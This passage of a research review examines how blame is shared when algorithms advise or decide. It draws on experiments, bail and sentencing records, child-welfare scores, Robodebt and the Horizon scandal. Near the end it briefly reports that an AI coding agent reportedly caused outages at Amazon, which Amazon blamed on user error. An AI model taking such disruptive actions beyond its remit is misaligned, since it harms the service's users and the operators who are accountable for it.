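The self-serving tendency to hold an AI responsible also affects how harshly people judge the humans involved. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 Americans to imagine a self-driving Tesla that hits a pedestrian after its owner selected an "Assertive" driving style. Half imagined that they owned the car, and half that someone called Alex did. On a scale from −50 to 50, where negative numbers meant blame and feeling bad, the first group rated themselves −32.6 on average and the second group rated Alex −36.0.

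Participants also rated the car as slightly more aware when it was their own (3.9 out of 7, against 3.5 otherwise). Dong and Bocian treat this rating as a measure of responsibility, but it is a weak one, since a car can sense its surroundings well without being to blame for anything. Their second experiment varied the AI's responsibility directly and supported the same conclusion. In a third, participants judged members of their own group more leniently than outsiders.

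The differences are small, but they suggest how officials could feel less responsible than other people hold them. An official might sincerely think the software was partly responsible for a bad decision, while the people affected see no reason to blame the official any less. Colleagues might be more sympathetic than the public because they belong to the same group as the official.

### A judge who follows the algorithm

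Legal scholars have worried that an algorithm gives judges political cover. If a judge follows its advice and the case ends badly, some of the blame will go to the algorithm, but if the judge rejects the advice, the public will be angrier about a bad outcome than if there had been no advice. Judges would then have good reason to follow the advice.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both predictions in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). In their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge either decides alone or first receives advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and then follows or rejects it.

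In the first experiment, with 2,765 Americans, participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed a judge who rejected its advice more, by about 6%. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. A second experiment, with 1,423 people, found no significant differences.

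Some participants in the second experiment thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgement, and they blamed the judge more for it. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the statistical method behind it is open to dispute. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least did. A judge whose voters trust experts may therefore have some reason to fear overruling an algorithm.

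The apparent conflict between these results and those of Feier and colleagues may come from a difference in the situations. Nobody expects people to solve a logic puzzle personally, so delegating it is reasonable, whereas a judge is expected to decide cases personally. Delegating may protect people from blame only when they had no particular duty to make the decision themselves, and many officials who use automated systems do have that duty.

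### Blaming the machine as well

Several other studies confirm that people will blame a machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used real cases from Florida in which a program called COMPAS had estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. About 200 people assessed an AI or human that advised a bail judge, and about 200 others assessed an AI or human that made the bail decision itself. In both experiments, participants blamed the AI about as much as the human. They also thought that both should justify their decisions, although they thought humans had more authority and skill to do the job, and more of a duty to do it.

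Participants blamed AI and human advisers equally, but this gives the claim only limited support. They did not rate the judge who had followed the advice, so the study cannot show whether the AI took any blame away from the judge. Participants also agreed less with statements that the AI or human adviser deserved blame, or should compensate anyone, than with the other statements about responsibility.

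Other studies disagree on whether people blame machines less or more than humans. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 Americans stories about harm in medicine and war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for AI systems and robots and 2.41 for humans. *Road rage against the machine*, a study of driverless cars, reports that earlier research tended to find more blame for machines than for humans for identical harm. The type of harm may explain some of this disagreement. A crash seems like a failure of competence, whereas sexist hiring suggests a motive that people doubt a machine can have.

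Oddly, the participants who wanted to punish machines mostly did not believe it would work. They doubted that punishment would deter an AI or give it what it deserved, and they opposed letting AI systems own the assets needed to pay compensation. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, similarly found that people punish machines but get less sense of justice from it than from punishing humans. Dolan (2023), in *Held responsible, yet mere tools*, reports that participants in a study held AI driving assistants responsible while still regarding them as tools.

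Danaher has called this mismatch a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a suitable target. One danger is that, if punishing the machine does not satisfy them, they will punish whichever human is easiest to find.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators who appear to be in charge of an automated system, but have little control over it, can absorb the blame when it fails. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operators protect the technology.

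One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed, when it meant only that the valve had received the command to close. A misleading reading on another instrument made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

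The operators had acted on their instrument readings, but they were easy to blame because the emergency system would have kept cooling the reactor if they had left it alone. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor problem into a serious accident. It also looked beyond the operators and criticised their training, the written procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

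The case therefore better illustrates how operators attract blame than how everyone else escapes it. Elish also chose cases that fit the idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is.

### Can deployers be shielded while operators are exposed?

Elish argues that blame moves to a human rather than to the machine. This seems to contradict the claim about the location of liability, but both could be true of different people. A deployer might benefit from confusion over who made a decision, while the affected person blames the operator, as Tammy Dobbs did in Arkansas.

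The punishment study by Lima and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Some participants read that a human had supervised the AI or robot, and others read that it was completely autonomous. Those who read about a supervisor assigned more responsibility and punishment to the supervisor and less to the other parties, such as the manufacturer. Mentioning a supervisor therefore seems to have protected the companies somewhat. But the stories gave little detail about what the supervisor could have done, so participants may have reasonably assumed that a supervisor could step in.

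Feier and colleagues cite other research, by Shank and co-authors, in which people put less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans who worked without one. But Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. An operator may therefore get less blame than someone who works without an AI, but more than the machine.

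Operators could still be getting too much blame. A crumple zone exists only if they get more blame than their control over the outcome justifies, so a test would have to measure both blame and control. Douer and Meyer's formula for the human share might help measure control. Researchers could vary an operator's influence on the result and see whether blame falls with it. The judge in Ozer's experiments is not a good example of a crumple zone, because the judge was free to reject the advice and may have deserved the blame.

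Evidence that deployers are shielded from blame is weaker still. Bigman's participants were only slightly more lenient towards a company with a biased algorithm, and in one study the difference was not significant. The people who lost care in Arkansas sued the department, though they may have been angry with their assessors.

People distributed blame very differently after a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators faulted Vasquez for not watching the road, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Some Arizonans attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who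 had nothing to do with the crash. Elish's description fits Vasquez's treatment in the criminal case, but hardly fits the other responses.

### What invented stories leave out

Experiments with invented stories assign participants to different versions at random, so they can show that replacing a human with a machine changes people's answers. They are less informative about what happens after a real decision. Bigman's participants learned from an "external audit" why the company had hired so few women, but Dobbs and her assessor had no such explanation. A deployer may be much safer from blame when nobody can find the cause than when the cause is explained.

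The questions can also influence the answers. Someone who would not have thought to blame an algorithm may do so when asked in a survey how much blame it deserves. Participants have also lost nothing themselves. Bigman and colleagues point out that they studied bystanders, not victims of discrimination, and in their large British sample the drop in outrage at the algorithm was clearer among men than among women. The ratings don't always translate into action either. In Ozer's first experiment, the algorithm made no difference to whether participants would vote for the judge. Feier's experiment avoids some of these problems by using real money, but the sums were tiny.

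### Blame for AI agents and chatbots

Most of these experiments describe software that scores people or gives advice. Blame might work differently for AI agents, which do more of the work themselves, and for chatbots, which can seem human because of how they talk. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) reports that participants in Minjoo Joo's research blamed an AI more when they thought it had a more human-like mind. When Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions, participants thought it was more prejudiced but were no more outraged. A chatbot's human manner may therefore attract blame without making people angrier about what it did.

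In the opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that people who blame AI often have a point. They think complaints about AI can help investigators find out which humans are responsible, whereas Nissenbaum called the computer a scapegoat. The complaint "I don't know how it works" suggests that designers have explained too little, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an institution has taken too much authority away from its staff. A complaint that the system should never have allowed something suggests that the system has broken a moral or safety rule.

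Someone still has to follow up on these complaints, and the article does not test whether institutions that listen to them find the cause more often.

Companies do not always blame the AI. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions. Killoran and Park also cite a February 2026 report in Tom's Hardware that an AI coding agent had caused outages at Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon attributed both outages to user error.

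## Records from courts and agencies that use scores

Participants in Ozer's experiments were no more lenient toward a judge who followed an algorithm. Judges may still expect the public to be more lenient, and this could affect their decisions. Court and agency records show how professionals behave when the consequences are real. One common measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which they reject a system's recommendation. The rate alone is weak evidence of how they treat responsibility, because a judge can follow a recommendation out of agreement, trust, obedience or a wish for political cover. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that a wish for cover would produce but the other motives would not.

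### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must first put up money. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. Keith White, for example, spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. At the time, the state scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a past violent conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge then decided within minutes.

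A risk level is a prediction and does not settle what a judge should do. In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

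The legislature made a policy choice when it set the cutoff for recommending release at scores below 14. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

### How a recommendation can change the cost of a mistake

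Albright tested two explanations of how recommendations might work. If they only inform judges about risk, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk levels. But a recommendation might also make a mistake less damaging to the judge.

Bail mistakes are lopsided. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can ever prove it. Albright's model assumes that judges care about damage to their reputation and compare the expected cost of each option. A judge requires money if

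P(m) × C(m) > P(d) × C(d)

P(m) is the chance that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court after release, and C(m) is how much the resulting criticism would hurt the judge. P(d) is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and goes to jail, and C(d) is how much having jailed someone would hurt the judge.

Suppose that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay, and that jailing someone costs the judge 3 points on some scale of reputation. With invented numbers for the criticism, the judge would decide as follows:

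| Recommendation | Cost of criticism after misconduct | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of money bail | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Money bail |
| Release | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Release |
| Money bail | 15 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Money bail |

The defendant's risk is the same in all three rows. Without a recommendation, this judge would release anyone whose risk of misconduct was below 15%. A recommendation to release raises that limit to 25%, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong. A recommendation to require money bail lowers the limit to 10%, because a judge who ignored it would look reckless. Protection from blame can therefore make decisions more lenient or harsher, depending on what the system recommends.

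Kentucky had no harsher recommendations, but Albright cites examples from elsewhere. A Milwaukee prosecutor's office asked for low bail for a man who went on to kill, and the prosecutor's critics complained that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist said it was hard to ignore a high-risk warning about a patient: "you're just going to let them go?"

### What happened near the cut-off

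After the law took effect, the proportion of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The proportion of high-risk defendants released this way did not rise similarly.

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, who differed little in risk. Under the new law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release a defendant with a score of 13, the highest moderate score, than one with a score of 14. Some of this gap had other causes. Judges may be stricter with anyone labelled "high risk", and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a past felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, which leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who got lenient bail.

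The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some of the change might come from judges who were hearing the levels for the first time. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% or so reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. Albright's earlier version, from 2024, put the increase at 50%.

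A simpler test gave a similar result. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had a score of zero. Their low risk was obvious without a checklist, so the recommendation could have given judges almost no new information about how dangerous they were. Judges had already been releasing 66% of these defendants without money bail, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

### Was it cover?

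The Kentucky results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that judges wanted protection from blame. Some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature wanted, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason for disagreeing in a call that lasted a few minutes. Albright reports that after changes to bail in New York, judges there often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Judges would say this whether they wanted to avoid blame or were simply obeying the law.

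Albright's wording has varied, from recommendations giving judges "reputational cover" in the 2024 version to results "consistent with" reduced liability in the 2025 version. An abstract by Albright on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include guilt or the effort of giving a reason. A judge who felt less responsible when following a recommendation would behave exactly like one who only feared bad press, so bail records do not show which motive a judge had.

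If judges were shielded from blame, it was mostly by other people. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature that made the recommendation. Responsibility would then have moved from judges to lawmakers, and the checklist would only have determined which defendants the recommendation covered. Sentencing guidelines influenced judges in much the same way long before courts used risk scores. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, who used arithmetic mistakes in guideline calculations to show that even a wrong recommendation affected sentences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that judges in Maryland accepted mistakes that favoured violent offenders more readily than mistakes that made the recommended sentence too long.

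Kentucky's judges still rejected the recommendation in about half of cases, if 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail before the law and the law raised that share by 15 percentage points. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's, because some of the people released without money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Defendants also did not benefit equally. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that earlier work by Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

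### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

Virginia began using a risk score statewide in 2002 to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. If a defendant convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence scored low enough, an official ticked a box on the judge's cover sheet that read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative, called diversion, usually meant probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison.

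In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges followed this recommendation only 44% of the time. Judges also diverted 16% of defendants who had no recommendation. The recommendation still affected sentencing. Defendants who narrowly missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those who narrowly qualified, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

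Judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for five or more past terms in jail or prison. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. Among defendants without a recommendation, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than comparable white ones. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model to see whether judges had noticed dangers that the official score missed, and found no sign that they had. Judges seem to have thought that young people deserved more mercy, whatever their risk. If judges had followed every recommendation, the score would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration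 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, instead of by 4.

Judges who departed from the recommendation seem to have still regarded the sentence as their own decision. One said of the risk scores, "I also don't go to psychics." But judges who followed the recommendation may have felt just as responsible, and some departures were not really the judge's choice, because most felony convictions came from guilty pleas and the prosecution and defence had often agreed on the sentence beforehand.

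### A tool for longer sentences that shortened some

The best evidence that risk scores shielded Virginia judges from blame for lenient sentences comes from a separate score for sex offenders, introduced in 2001. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score left the recommendation unchanged. The score could therefore justify only longer sentences, yet after 2001 people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

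Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges used a low score as a second opinion. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A judge can cite a low score if someone given a lenient sentence reoffends. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender whose case featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

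A fall in the average sentence is easier to explain if judges had wanted to be lenient to some offenders but had been afraid to than if the score only informed them about risk. Information about risk could explain some shorter sentences, since judges learned which offenders ranked lowest, but it should also have led to longer sentences for those who ranked highest. The ranking also gave judges no reason to think that offenders as a group were safer than they had believed. Sentences for sexual assault, however, rose sharply. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) attribute this to a change in the guidelines that also raised the minimum recommended sentence for that crime, which made leniency harder to justify. They describe the score as a possible "political or moral shield" that could reduce either blame or guilt.

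The score for nonviolent offenders fits this explanation less well. It openly recommended leniency, but average sentences did not change, because judges became harsher towards defendants who did not get the recommendation. Perhaps judges needed less protection from blame in drug and theft cases, which seldom cause an outcry. Or perhaps the lack of a recommendation made leniency look riskier, as a recommendation to detain would.

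### Judges before an election

If judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, they should do so more when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions soon returned to normal afterwards. An algorithm does not become more accurate before an election, so trust in its predictions is a poor explanation for the change. But judges might get tougher on everyone when they need votes. The evidence for blame avoidance would be stronger if they became harsher only towards defendants the algorithm had flagged.

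A change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement also suggests that recommendations affect leniency. As Albright reports, David Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release for some detainees. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

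Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call screeners, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, saw a score from 1 to 20. The software labelled some of the most serious cases "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still decline to investigate them if a supervisor approved.

The county later discovered that a fault had entered zeros for some families' records, so screeners had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores to find out whether the screeners had been misled. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of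 those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

Unlike the students in the cockpit experiments, these screeners did not simply follow a faulty machine. They had heard the calls, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. Newer staff might rely on it more. Most of the score's errors were also small. The system did influence the screeners, though. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of cases that met the mandatory standard, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain some of that rise, since screeners may have wanted to avoid blame or just the extra step.

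*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar score without a mandatory label. In a randomised trial of 4,681 cases, teams of about five social workers could see the score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in cases where the team could see the score. Seeing the score did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children, though it probably would have if they had feared blame for ignoring a high score. They seem instead to have paid more attention to what had recently changed in a family.

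The contrast with Allegheny County supports Albright's distinction between predictions and recommendations, since workers in the trial saw only a number and did not become more likely to act on high scores. But they also decided in teams and did not have to look at the score, so the missing label may not be the only reason.

### What override rates leave out

Override rates vary widely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode AI. A high override rate does not show that people are taking more care. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than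 random. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making better use of details such as the circumstances of the offence.

Most available figures on health insurance measure how often patients win appeals, not how often an insurer's own reviewers overrule its software. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people, in which nearly 82% of appeals against refusals to approve care in advance succeeded. In New York, the success rate for appeals against denied claims rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. These figures include mistakes made by people as well as by software. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the figures don't show what share of all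 denials were wrong.

Some rules do not allow overrides. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in October 2026 that assessors of older people's care needs could not change an automated result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Like the Arkansas nurses, these assessors have an override rate of zero whether or not they agree with the results. The government expects to let people request a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

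## Inquiries and testimony from systems that did harm

Court and agency records cover thousands of routine decisions but seldom show what the decision-makers were thinking. Public inquiries can find out more because they can demand emails and legal advice and question ministers and engineers under oath. But governments set them up only after something has gone badly wrong. Two of the best-known inquiries concern Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, and Horizon, the accounting software of the British Post Office.

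### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

The Australian government started Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax office records, and software took over much of the checking that staff used to do. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

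Benefits in Australia depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for a longer period, often a year. Unless the recipient supplied better evidence, the scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she has no income. Her income for the year is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

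| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, and reporting her income honestly every fortnight would not have protected her. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. To disprove a debt, they often had to find payslips that were several years old.

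Automation increased the scale of a mistake that a clerk with a calculator could have made. The department's staff had sometimes used averages before, but they had looked into only about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Canberra Daily reported that the scheme was also linked to a number of suicides.

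### What officials and ministers knew

In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging alone would not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The government kept using averaging until November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared a debt based on it invalid.

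Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). In the preface to her report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described a rushed scheme and "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". This lack of thought could be a sign of moral distance. But Holmes also described public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Officials who hid the legal problem must have known about it, and probably expected to be blamed for it.

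Ministers did not blame the computer either. While Robodebt was running, they insisted that nothing important had changed. Holmes found a "constant misrepresentation" that the scheme assessed income and calculated debts in the same way as before, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Bill Shorten, who read out the finding, belonged to the rival Labor Party and had campaigned against Robodebt, but he was quoting Holmes's report.

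Holmes also criticised individual ministers. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, said officials had told him that averaging was an established practice. Holmes rejected this evidence as untrue and found that Morrison had failed to ensure Cabinet was properly informed. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes Holmes's finding that a later minister, Stuart Robert, defended the debts with statistics he "knew could not be right". Robert said a minister has to support the government's policy in public. He was clearly displacing responsibility, but onto the Cabinet rather than the software.

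Some staff who worked on individual cases felt answerable. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in 2017 to warn that the scheme was producing false debts. Taylor objected to what the automated system did to people even though she worked with it every day, while senior officials who seldom met a recipient did not object.

### Who answered for Robodebt

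The government answered for Robodebt mainly by paying. In 2020 it settled a class action for about A$1.2 billion, most of which was refunds and cancelled debts, without admitting liability. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the victims' lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Individual officials faced much milder consequences. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that the Australian Public Service Commission found 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, which included failing to make sure anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept staff from raising problems. The commission could not punish people who had already left the public service.

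Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In March 2026 the NACC announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its investigation of the scheme in 2017. It did not refer either of them for prosecution, because criminal courts could not use their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak. Both have retired (The Point, 2026).

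The other four, whom the magazine Information Age names as Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, were not found corrupt. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of Holmes's main criticisms. But the anti-corruption commission had examined only a few specific events, and it was deciding whether people were corrupt, a narrower question than whether they were responsible. Campbell was not corrupt by its definition but had broken the code of conduct 12 times.

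These bodies had little trouble identifying the people who had designed, approved and defended the scheme. The obstacles to punishing them were retirement, rules of evidence and the high standard for proving corruption, not a belief that the computer was responsible.

### How Horizon made branch managers look like thieves

Most British post offices are small shops run by self-employed managers known as subpostmasters. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters regularly counted the cash and stock in their branch and compared the count with Horizon's total. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

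Faults in the software could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a manager in Scotland was recording an £8,000 cash delivery when the screen froze. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded a new delivery with each press. It showed £32,000 in total, so she appeared to have lost £24,000.

Many managers covered shortfalls with their own savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong, because they could not start the next accounting period until the books balanced. The Post Office could then accuse them of false accounting as well as theft. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

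The branch managers both operated the system and were harmed by it. They were held responsible for the software's mistakes, much as Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict. They had even less control than the nuclear plant operators in her example.

### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for the managers to defend themselves. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. It thought the rule was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that courts could rely on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Parliament repealed section 69 in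 1999, with effect from 2000, while Horizon was still new.

The presumption is reasonable for a device like a speedometer, which anyone can test against another. It is less reasonable for a large accounting system whose faults appear only in unusual circumstances. A defendant could still challenge Horizon by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults, and the managers could see only their own screens.

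Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data. A jury convicted her of theft in October 2010. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that could put branch accounts out of balance, but they did not tell the defence. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

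The presumption required courts to accept a computer's output until somebody showed a reason not to. It amounts to a legal form of deference, which is the first step in the claim about the location of liability. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began asking whether the rule should change.

### Who knew that Horizon was unreliable

Some Post Office investigators may have sincerely believed that Horizon was right. An investigator who thinks a branch manager is a thief has no reason to feel guilty about prosecuting her. This differs from feeling less answerable for a harm, because the investigator does not think there has been one.

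That defence became much weaker in July 2013, when the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office about Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had used in court. Clarke wrote that Jenkins had known about bugs in Horizon and failed to disclose them. The Post Office stopped most of its prosecutions but did not tell people who had already been convicted about Clarke's advice. When a group of more than 500 managers sued, the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs could and did cause shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

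Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, published the first volume of its final report, on the harm to branch managers and their compensation, in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He deferred a detailed account of blame to a later volume.

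Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry in 2024 that she had been "too trusting" and that colleagues had not given her important information. Other witnesses also said they had relied on lawyers, engineers or managers to tell them about problems. Albert Bandura described this kind of diffusion of responsibility through an organisation, and it could have happened with paper accounts. Horizon added to the problem because most of the people involved could not check its figures themselves.

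The Post Office defended its Horizon computer system for two decades. If automated systems distance decision-makers from the people they affect, one would expect an organisation in trouble to blame the computer instead. But the Post Office had little choice, because admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have undermined the convictions of the subpostmasters it had prosecuted.

### The Stanford vaccine formula

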